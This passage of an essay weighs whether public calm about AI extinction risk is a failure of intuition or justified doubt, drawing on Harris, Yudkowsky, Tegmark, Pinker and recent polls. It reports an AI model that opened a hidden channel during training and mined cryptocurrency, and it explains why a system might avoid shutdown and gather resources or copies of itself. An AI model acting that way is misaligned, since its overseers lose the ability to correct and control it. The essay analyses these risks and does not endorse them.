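# Public Calm about AI Risk: Failure of Intuition or Justified Skepticism?

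## Why do Sam Harris and others say that people underreact to AI?

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some scientists and writers consider the danger serious and are baffled that most people carry on as usual. Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the investor Marc Andreessen, consider it overstated. The dispute is therefore also about whether public calm comes from a defect in human intuition or is a reasonable response to a weak case.

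"Calm" can mean feeling little fear, judging the danger improbable, or giving it low priority in what one does. People are often calm in one sense but not another. For example, a smoker may know the odds but feel no fear and keep smoking, while a nervous flyer may be terrified but still board a plane they judge safe. Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI worries them, so they aren't calm in every sense, but they may still give the danger low priority in what they do.

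### Harris's 2016 talk

The best-known complaint that people are too calm about AI comes from Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author who hosts the podcast *Making Sense*. In his June 2016 TEDSummit talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris said that many people suffer from "a failure of intuition", an inability to detect a certain kind of danger. He claims that progress in AI is likely to destroy humanity or provoke it into destroying itself, and that people who hear this and stay cheerful have something wrong with their emotional responses. The second claim depends on the first, since it isn't a failure to be unafraid of a small danger, but it doesn't follow from the first. Someone who has worked through the argument and rejected a premise may be mistaken about AI without being emotionally unresponsive to danger.

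Harris begins by comparing the dangers of AI with famine. If he convinced his listeners that their grandchildren, or their grandchildren's grandchildren, would probably live through a global famine, he says, they wouldn't leave thinking the talk had been interesting. "Death by science fiction", on the other hand, is fun, so people seem "unable to marshal an appropriate emotional response". Harris says he can't summon the fear either, even while giving a talk about the danger.

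That admission is stronger evidence than the famine story, in which Harris stipulates that the audience believes him. He can't stipulate that about AI, so a listener who enjoys the talk may just doubt the danger. Harris himself judges the danger likely and gives it enough priority to warn people from a stage, yet he still feels little, so he is calm in only one of the three senses. This is a real instance of feeling lagging behind belief, though it is a single, self-reported case.

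Harris then describes two possible futures, which he presents as doors. In the first, humanity stops improving its computers. Harris thinks intelligence is so valuable that only something on the scale of a nuclear war or an asteroid impact could stop this progress permanently. In the second, improvement continues, machines surpass their makers and start improving themselves, and the process may run away in what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". Harris leaves out a third option, which is to deliberately stop short of superintelligence while keeping the rest of computing. His reason is that "there's no brake to pull", a prediction about politics that he doesn't argue for at any length.

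Anyone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive must, he says, find fault with one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems. Brains consist of atoms and manage to think flexibly, so other arrangements of atoms can do it too.
2. People will keep improving their machines, because they want to cure Alzheimer's and cancer, understand economies and do better climate science.
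3. Humans do not stand at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it. Harris puts a chicken, an ordinary person and the mathematician John von Neumann on one line, and thinks it overwhelmingly likely that the line runs on far past von Neumann.

He concludes from these assumptions that the rate of progress is irrelevant, since "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". That doesn't quite follow, because progress can continue forever without ever reaching the human level. Half a step, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, never adds up to more than one step. The conclusion requires that gains don't peter out below the human level, and the third assumption establishes only that there is room above that level. After the past decade in AI, few people would rely much on this gap in the argument.

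Harris adds that a machine could outperform people through speed alone. He imagines one no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He says electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so in one week the machine would do a million weeks of thinking. That is a little over 19,000 years, which he rounds to 20,000. By the same calculation, a six-month lead over a rival becomes a lead of 500,000 years.

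The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on a mind being as fast as its components allow. The machine must need no more steps per thought than a brain does, and it must never have to wait for its own memory. The estimate also depends on thinking being the slow part of research. A biologist who thinks a million times faster still has to wait for cells to divide, and Pinker stresses that knowledge requires experiment as well as thought. The figure is far better suited to work that can be done entirely inside a computer, such as mathematics or programming, than to medicine.

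The three assumptions, if they hold, support the claim that superintelligence will come, but not that it will be dangerous. For that, Harris adds the premise that machines will be so much more competent than people that "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own could destroy us". He compares this to how people treat ants. People don't hate ants and sometimes step over them on the sidewalk, but they wipe out a colony without a qualm when they put up a building. The analogy shows that indifference would be enough to cause harm, even without malice. But ants did not design humans, so it does not show that the machines' goals will diverge from ours, or that their builders couldn't notice and correct the divergence in time. On correction, Harris says only that we seem to have one chance to get the initial conditions right with a machine that can change itself. He also describes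 dangers that don't require divergent goals. He expects even a perfectly obedient superintelligence to bring extreme inequality, and thinks the mere rumor of one could set off a panic among rival powers.

Harris is bothered most by the reassurance that superintelligent AI is 50 or 100 years off. He quotes one researcher's quip that worrying about AI safety is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and calls the appeal to time "a total non sequitur", because nobody knows how long it will take to create the conditions for building superintelligence safely. Borrowing an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he says people would feel more urgency if aliens sent word that they would land in 50 years. Harris is right that an arrival date means little until it is compared with the time preparation takes. If preparation takes sixty years, fifty is too few. But the date still matters.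 If useful safety work requires knowing roughly what the machines will look like, much of the early effort will be wasted, and a person with limited money could sensibly spend it on a nearer problem.

### What Harris kept and what he changed

Harris has often returned to the subject on his podcast, *Making Sense*. In the September 2025 episode *Can We Survive AI?*, he talked to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The nonprofit spent years researching how to make a powerful AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and now mainly warns that nobody will manage it in time. Harris promised a long attempt to diagnose "why people's intuitions are so bad", then softened this to how bad they seem from his guests' point of view.

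The guests gave a reason, which the TED talk had not, to expect the goals to diverge from ours. Developers don't write a modern AI line by line. They start with billions of random numbers, feed in enormous amounts of text, and let an automatic procedure called gradient descent nudge each number up or down depending on whether it helped predict the next word. They understand this procedure but not what the finished numbers do. When an early Microsoft chatbot told a reporter it loved him and tried to break up his marriage, the engineers had no line of code they could switch off to stop it. A machine also doesn't need a survival instinct to protect itself. A robot sent to fetch coffee has reason to avoid an oncoming bus, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is wrecked. These arguments make unwanted goals plausible, but they fall well short of showing that such goals would be fatal.

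Soares also described an experience that is hard to reconcile with the idea that bad intuitions are to blame. After the release of ChatGPT, he went to meetings with policymakers prepared with a book's worth of rebuttals, but they told him the simple version of the argument made sense. He had met much more resistance in Silicon Valley, where, as he put it, people's salaries depend on not believing it. Policymakers who agree to such a meeting are not a random sample. Still, if outsiders accept the argument easily and insiders resist it, the cause can't be a blind spot that all humans share.

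The old theme came back almost whole in April 2026, when Harris spoke to Tristan Harris (no relation), co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for its criticism of social media. On *Making Sense* (2026) Sam Harris recalled the TED talk and repeated that all of this is fun to think about, with radioactive contamination now standing in for famine. The millionfold speed-up returned as well: a partner in conversation who thought that fast would have two weeks to choose each sentence. (The sum works for a pause of just over a second.)

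Sam Harris calls it a "non sequitur" to dismiss AI risk because the technology is far off. He applied this criticism to Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the field, who by Harris's account grew alarmed only when progress suddenly outran everyone's expectations. Sam Harris can't see why the date should have mattered so much, but Hinton seems to have changed his mind because the evidence changed. Tristan Harris said he also dismissed the risk around 2015 because the technology was nowhere close, and later decided he had been wrong. Both men were calm at first because of a judgment about timing, and they changed their minds because of facts, not because their emotional responses had been corrected.

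In 2016, Harris was puzzled by everyone's reaction to AI, including his own. In 2026 he is puzzled mainly by well-informed optimists, such as the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, and says he has "no theory of mind" for people who are still not worried at all. The race between companies and countries, which he had already raised in the TED talk, is now central to his argument, and he now thinks its logic is what people cannot break free of. He also hopes for less now. In 2016 he wanted something like a Manhattan Project for AI safety. Ten years later he says that a "Chernobyl-scale event might be the best-case scenario", because it might frighten China and America into cooperating.

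The two men quietly disagreed about whether ignorance explains the underreaction. Tristan Harris described a model at the Chinese company Alibaba that, during training, opened a hidden channel to the outside world and began mining cryptocurrency. He thinks that people don't know about such cases, and that leaders who did would change course. Sam Harris agreed that few leaders had heard of it but saw "still a barrier to internalizing any of these examples", which in his experience produce laughter as much as anything else. One could test this by telling people about such cases, which should alarm them if ignorance is the problem.

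### Yudkowsky on bias and on looking foolish

Yudkowsky had given a more detailed psychological explanation long before he appeared on the podcast. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reviews decades of experiments on human error and considers how each error might distort thinking about catastrophe. People judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody remembers an extinction. Residents of flood plains, he notes, tend to treat the worst flood in their recent experience as the worst that could happen. Without memories to draw on, people turn to films, and reporters cite *Terminator* as if it were a precedent. People also combine risk and benefit into a single good or bad feeling about a technology. When experimenters gave people information that raised their estimate of a technology's benefits, their estimate of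 its risks fell, even though the benefits had no logical bearing on the risks. Yudkowsky reports that he made the same mistake with AI, which at first gave him no anxiety because he expected the largest benefits of all from it.

Another possible reason is scope neglect, the tendency for concern to grow far less than the number of lives at stake. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would accept to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People are only a little more sensitive to scale when human lives are at stake. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the stated risk of death raised what people would pay about fourfold. Yudkowsky suspects that extinction prompts a "different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve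 to survive. This was his own observation in 2008, and psychologists have since run experiments on how people judge extinction.

Biases can also make people overestimate a risk. The same chapter reports that people overestimate rare, newsworthy causes of death, and that adding detail to a story makes it seem more probable when it can only make it less so. These findings suggest that people would also overestimate the probability of a vivid story in which a machine escapes, copies itself and exterminates its makers. Biases can explain why people underreact, but they are not evidence that people do. Yudkowsky recognizes this and tells his readers to refute an opponent's factual claims before diagnosing the opponent's psychology.

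In his 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked why so many researchers were content to wait for a clear sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was approaching. AGI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. He drew on a famous experiment from Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), in which students completed a questionnaire as smoke began to fill the room. Of those who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. In groups of three ordinary participants, someone reported it in only three groups out of eight (38 percent). When a student sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, the figure was 10 percent. If three people each had an independent 75 percent chance of reporting it, at least one would do so in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³), so the presence of other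 people greatly reduced reporting.

Part of the usual explanation is that each person leaves the problem to someone else. Yudkowsky focuses on another part, pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone looks around for clues while trying to appear calm, sees only calm faces, and concludes that there is no emergency. On his reading, the students held back more from fear of embarrassment than from doubt about the smoke. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm bell, since most alarms are false. But people can leave without embarrassment when a bell rings, because it creates common knowledge: everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

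Yudkowsky argues that there will be no fire alarm for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign of it until it exists. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also offers a test for people who say the timing is too uncertain for them to act. He asks them to imagine that they give AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years, and that everyone on Earth agrees and thinks a certain response is proper. If acting now feels very different from acting in that world, uncertainty about the date is not what makes them hesitate.

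Nine years on, the prediction has held up fairly well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test and the creation of art among the feats that people once proposed as signals, and AI has managed them all without any general agreement that AGI was near. Its example of what an alarm might look like was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI had already achieved that by the September 2025 podcast, where the guests mentioned it partly to point out that such systems still struggled with simple riddles. ChatGPT fits the prediction less well, because by Soares's account it made policymakers willing to talk about the subject at all, which is a good part of what an alarm does.

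The smoke-filled room experiment supports the argument less than its fame suggests. Eight groups is a small sample, and the 10 percent figure comes from trials that used actors. A later study of video footage of real public conflicts in several countries, quoted by the podcast Skeptoid, found that bystanders usually do step in and that help is more likely when more of them are present. But those conflicts were obvious emergencies, and Yudkowsky's point is about emergencies that aren't obvious. More importantly, the students had only a short while to react and no way to investigate, whereas people have had years to examine the arguments about AI. Some who did so came away calm, for reasons they defend in public.

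### Tegmark's asteroid

Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, blames society more than individual psychology. His TIME essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) compares the reaction to AI with the 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect a comet (an asteroid in Tegmark's retelling) but lose out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists and what he calls "asteroid denial". He cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, and describes the most influential responses as "a combination of denial, mockery, and resignation". He then discusses thirteen excuses, including "There is no asteroid", "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it", and "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first", his version of the objection that a pause would hand the lead to China.

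Tegmark mentions cognitive biases, saying that people find exponential change hard to forecast and have trouble fearing what they have never experienced. But he also thinks people keep quiet because speaking up could hurt them. Companies fear regulation, researchers fear losing their funding, and most of the media avoid the subject. As evidence, he cites a statement in which present and past presidents of the largest AI society endorsed work on a long list of AI risks but left out superintelligence.

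The asteroid comparison makes AI risk seem better established than it is. Astronomers who give an impact a 10 percent chance have measured an orbit, and other astronomers can check it. AI researchers who say 10 percent are giving an opinion about a machine that nobody has built. Several of the thirteen excuses count as denial only if the danger is real; otherwise "It won't hit us for a long time" is a forecast, and possibly a good one. The film also weakens Harris's explanation. Its makers meant it as a satire of the response to climate change, which is one of the causes Harris suggests for his famine. If people shrug at climate change too, the fun of science fiction can't be the whole explanation.

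These writers agree that people underreact to AI but disagree about why. Harris thinks people can accept the danger without dreading it. Yudkowsky blames faulty judgment in his chapter and the fear of looking foolish in his later fire-alarm essay, while Tegmark mostly blames self-serving denial. These explanations lead to different predictions. If Harris is right, people who call extinction likely should report little fear of it. If the fire-alarm essay is right, people should express much more concern to a pollster in private than they show in what they say or do around others. If Tegmark is right, the calmest people should be those with the most to lose from regulation. That fits what Soares saw in Silicon Valley, but so does the simpler explanation that insiders are calm because they understand the technology better.

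## Is the public calm, and do people discount extinction?

In June 2018, well before ChatGPT, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked people to imagine machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical human. Of those surveyed, 34 percent expected the result to be bad on balance, and 12 percent picked the most negative answer, which mentioned possible human extinction. Still, more people supported developing AI (41 percent) than opposed it (22 percent).

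Public feeling about AI is much more negative now. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. It found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. Because wording can change such answers a good deal, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though many people chose a middle option when they had one. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, covered in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent said AI is developing too fast, while 8 percent said "too slowly," according to AP-NORC's own summary.

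None of these questions is about extinction. Someone could answer all of them gloomily while thinking only of deepfakes and layoffs.

### Worry about extinction itself

Answers to questions about extinction vary far more. The table compares four American polls from 2026. YouGov asked about technology in general, and the other three asked about AI: a survey in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a Politico survey described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

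| Poll | When and whom | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March, US adults | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% say likely |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | September 13–15, 2,064 adults | How large the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
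| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30, US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

The 73 percent in the last row and the 27 percent in the second are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival without calling extinction likely. If both samples resemble the country and views held steady over the summer, at least 46 percent of Americans worry about a danger they don't consider likely. They are calm in the sense that they judge the danger improbable, but they are still concerned about it.

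People may not be picturing the danger that Harris describes. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Still, a September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Most wanted AI development slowed, not stopped.

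Pollsters ask about fear itself less often. In an April survey of 2,000 people in Britain by King's College London (2026), 41 percent said they were afraid of AI, though the question didn't specify what they feared it would do. When YouGov (2026) let Americans choose as many feelings as they liked, they most often chose "cautious" (54 percent), "concerned" (47 percent) and "skeptical" (38 percent), all milder than dread. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) bases its headline on the Politico poll, which asked people how large the risk was, not how they felt about it.

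Attitudes also differ between countries. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that the share of Australians who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52 percent in 2024 to 64 percent in 2026. A blind spot common to all humans would not produce such differences by itself, so local experience, politics or trust in institutions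 must matter too.

### Why a worried public ranks AI low

The public's stated concern about AI differs widely from the issue's salience. Stated concern is the worry people report when a pollster asks them about a subject. Salience is how readily they raise the subject unprompted and how much it affects their votes and actions.

In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. That is about one in fourteen of those who expect extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. These ratios are rough because the published figures are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to make little difference to whether a voter treats AI as a leading issue.

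This is the best polling evidence for Harris's complaint that people accept the danger without responding to it. But it measures political priority, not emotion, and has other possible explanations. An issue won't help voters choose between candidates if neither has a plan for it. Some respondents may have ticked "likely" without much thought. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives.

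The way polls ask about AI also widens the gap. A question that names a danger brings it to mind, suggests that sensible people worry about it, and lets respondents agree without giving anything up. When an open question asks "What is the most important problem facing the country?", people must think of AI themselves and put it ahead of their other concerns. A ranking makes them compare it with everything else on the list. Elsey and Moss demonstrated the effect in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023). They showed Americans a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 59 percent agreed. When the same survey asked which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war. Both answers can be sincere, since people can support work on a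 danger they consider less likely than others.

When YouGov (2025) let people name up to three likely causes of extinction, nuclear war still led, with 55 percent. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, more people were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation (84 percent) and privacy (83 percent) than about technology ending the human race (41 percent). The pattern extends beyond the United States. In a June 2025 survey described in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

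The November 2026 midterm elections tested how much AI mattered to voters when it was constantly in the news. Most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But voters told Gallup that their top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

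After the 2026 midterms, the newsletter Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that campaign groups favoring AI safety did well while the industry's groups did poorly. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, described candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, utility bills blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. AI had become an election issue, but mostly because of present harms.

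### The Coxon resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

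The reaction of Coxon's colleagues made the story bigger. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) adds that Hubinger put the chance of extinction this decade above 10 percent, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The Wall Street Journal covered the resignation within hours, and the thread had 104 million views by the next day (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). By September 13 it had 169 million. A view means only that the thread appeared on someone's screen, but paddo counts 28 times as many views as for Jan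 Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI. Amodei then urged the leading American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

The episode counts against Tegmark's view that self-interest keeps people quiet, since several of the people who raised the alarm had a great deal of money at stake. It counts equally against the idea that insiders are calm because they understand the technology. In the Politico poll, taken within a week of the resignation, 26 percent of respondents said that AI leaders who warn of extinction are marketing their products, though about half thought the leaders believed what they said.

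The rise from 41 percent concerned in March to 73 percent in September can't readily be credited to Coxon's resignation, because the two figures come from different pollsters who asked different questions. Answers to more similarly worded questions barely changed. Quinnipiac found 53 percent expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63 percent in February, almost exactly AP-NORC's figure for October. A YouGov (2026) poll had already found 71 percent in early May. Opinion on the pace of AI was therefore about as negative before the resignation as after it.

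Concern about extinction has grown since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about it rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. A poll taken ten days after the resignation, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. A Clearer Thinking study of 16 worries about AI had found no significant effect of politics on overall concern, and demographic traits explained only 8 percent of the variation. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, so some of the new divide may come from people following politicians they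 trust. If so, the answers from both sides are weak evidence of how well people understand the underlying argument.

### How people judge extinction

Scope neglect is one possible reason why people might give extinction too little weight. It has led people to offer about as much money to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. For a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000; for one that killed 290,000, it was 100,000. People required the same grant to save about eleven times as many lives, apparently because each life was a smaller share of the deaths.

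That is inconsistent, but it doesn't obviously lead people to neglect extinction. People in the experiment cared about the proportion saved as well as the number. Extinction kills everyone, so someone who thinks in proportions should find it especially alarming.

The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested a different problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills 100 percent. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild civilization, which might then last for an immense time, while the second would destroy that whole future.

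Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested a version of this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using 2,507 British and American participants across several experiments. They replaced 99 percent with 80 percent and asked whether the gap was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or between 80 and 100 percent dead. They counted anyone who chose the second gap as finding extinction uniquely bad. In one of the main experiments, they randomly assigned people to different versions of the question.

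| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% |
| The same, but the victims are zebras | 44% |
| Nobody dies, but 80% or 100% of people become infertile | 47% |
| People die, and the question spells out the long-term consequences | 50% |
| People die, and survivors would go on to build an extremely good future | 77% |

Most people in the basic version were apparently thinking about the immediate deaths, which makes their answer correct, since the first gap contains four times as many deaths as the second. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when the horror of mass death was absent or when the researchers reminded them of the long-term consequences, so inattention explains part of the result. But half still disagreed with Parfit after the reminder. Some of them may think that people who are never born lose nothing,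 a position many philosophers defend.

The experiment is good evidence that people don't automatically count future generations, but much weaker evidence that they are too calm about AI. The questions don't mention AI, and they take the catastrophe as given, so the answers can't show whether people underestimate its probability. People can also want to prevent eight billion deaths without sharing Parfit's view, and participants in the same research generally thought that humanity should prevent extinction.

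Coleman, Caviola and colleagues come closer to measuring discounting in *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2024). Their typical American participant gave human extinction a 5 percent chance this century but said the chance would have to be around 30 percent before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. A 5 percent chance of eight billion people dying is 400 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Few other problems seem to be on that scale, so people who mean their estimate seem to give extinction too little weight.

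It is less clear whether they mean it. For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5 percent. Other participants saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X", and their median was 1 in 15 million. The second format could have nudged people toward tiny numbers, but the first makes anything below 1 percent awkward to express. A figure that can fall by a factor of 750,000 when the question changes is hardly a firm belief. Similarly, voters who call extinction "likely" and then rank the cost of living above it may be discounting a danger they believe in, or they may never have believed in it much.

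### A test of which warnings move people

Even a person who accepts the danger may not act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their local representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall.

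The authors, from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, work on mobilizing the public, and their paper is partly a campaign plan. They want AI to become a higher political priority so that governments regulate it, and they believe the arguments for existential risk are sound. This makes their result more interesting, since they would presumably have been glad to find that warnings about extinction persuade people. But their beliefs also affect how they explain the result. They write that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced.

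The test didn't examine any of those mechanisms. The first relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing worldview. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings across 21 laboratories. Ordinary disbelief would produce the same ranking, because someone who thinks AI will probably take jobs and probably won't kill everyone would find the warning about jobs more compelling.

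The method also only compares themes with each other, so one has to come last even if all six would lead people to contact their representatives. Nobody in the study actually signed anything or contacted anyone. With only three messages per theme, one poor slogan can greatly lower a theme's result, as the authors acknowledge about mental health. The abstract also overstates the results by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", when the body of the paper places it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The test is still useful to a campaigner deciding what to print on a leaflet, but it can't establish that people are unable to take extinction seriously. It also measured written messages without varying who delivered them. Coxon's warning was about extinction too, but it came from someone who had just quit his job over it.

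## Does Steven Pinker show that calm is justified?

Voters who rank AI below the cost of living may just doubt that it will kill them. Steven Pinker has defended that doubt since *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book about how much longer, safer and healthier most people's lives have become. In it, he treats climate change and nuclear war as real threats but an AI takeover as a fantasy. Popular Science published an excerpt, *We’re told to fear robots*, that contains most of his case. He argues that a smart machine needn't want power, that intelligence is a set of abilities that depend on hard-won knowledge, and that it doesn't grow without end. He adds that a machine clever enough to conquer the world wouldn't misread its instructions, and that engineers test what they build.

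In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to defend his views in a public debate. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast with one ending in which an AI exterminates humanity. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers debates with an audience vote a spectator sport. He apologized for any offense but still called most doom scenarios "preposterous". On October 6, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) set out to answer Pinker's arguments one by one and called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonorable. Pinker replied with a long essay on November 23.

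### Would a smarter machine want power?

Pinker compares the fear of superintelligence to a worry that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will "swoop out of the sky and seize our cattle". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and argues that intelligence doesn't supply the goal itself. In his view, humans are both intelligent and inclined to dominate because they evolved by competing with each other. He says a machine that people designed could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which are so obliging that they barbecue themselves for people to eat.

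People who fear AI also separate intelligence from goals. This is one reason for their fear, since it means intelligence alone won't make a machine kind. The weak part of Pinker's argument is "just as easily". As Yudkowsky and Soares told Harris, developers don't write goals into a modern AI, so they can't simply choose to build a shmoo.

A machine also doesn't need an evolved lust for power to have a reason to seek it. Very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running, and 10 percent if its operators switch it off. Avoiding shutdown raises its chance of success by 80 percentage points, whether the goal is to cure cancer or to win at chess. Money, computing power and spare copies of itself would also help with nearly any goal.

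Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with this idea. One recalled that Stuart Russell had outlined it to Pinker in a podcast debate. The complaint fairly describes what Pinker published in 2018 and 2019. He discusses machines that crave power and machines that take their orders too literally, but not machines that seek power as a means to something else.

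Still, a reason to seek power isn't always decisive. A system whose task ends this afternoon gains little from owning a data center, and a system that its operators would probably catch has a good reason not to try. Training may also instill a goal of deferring to people, which would weigh against the system's reasons to seek power. The argument is strongest for a system that plans far ahead, can expect to succeed, and is only weakly inclined to obey. Only experiments can show whether training produces such systems.

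In 2018 Pinker wrote that no program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". By Tristan Harris's account, the Alibaba model that later mined cryptocurrency was acquiring resources. That isn't taking over a lab, but it is what instrumental convergence predicts.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

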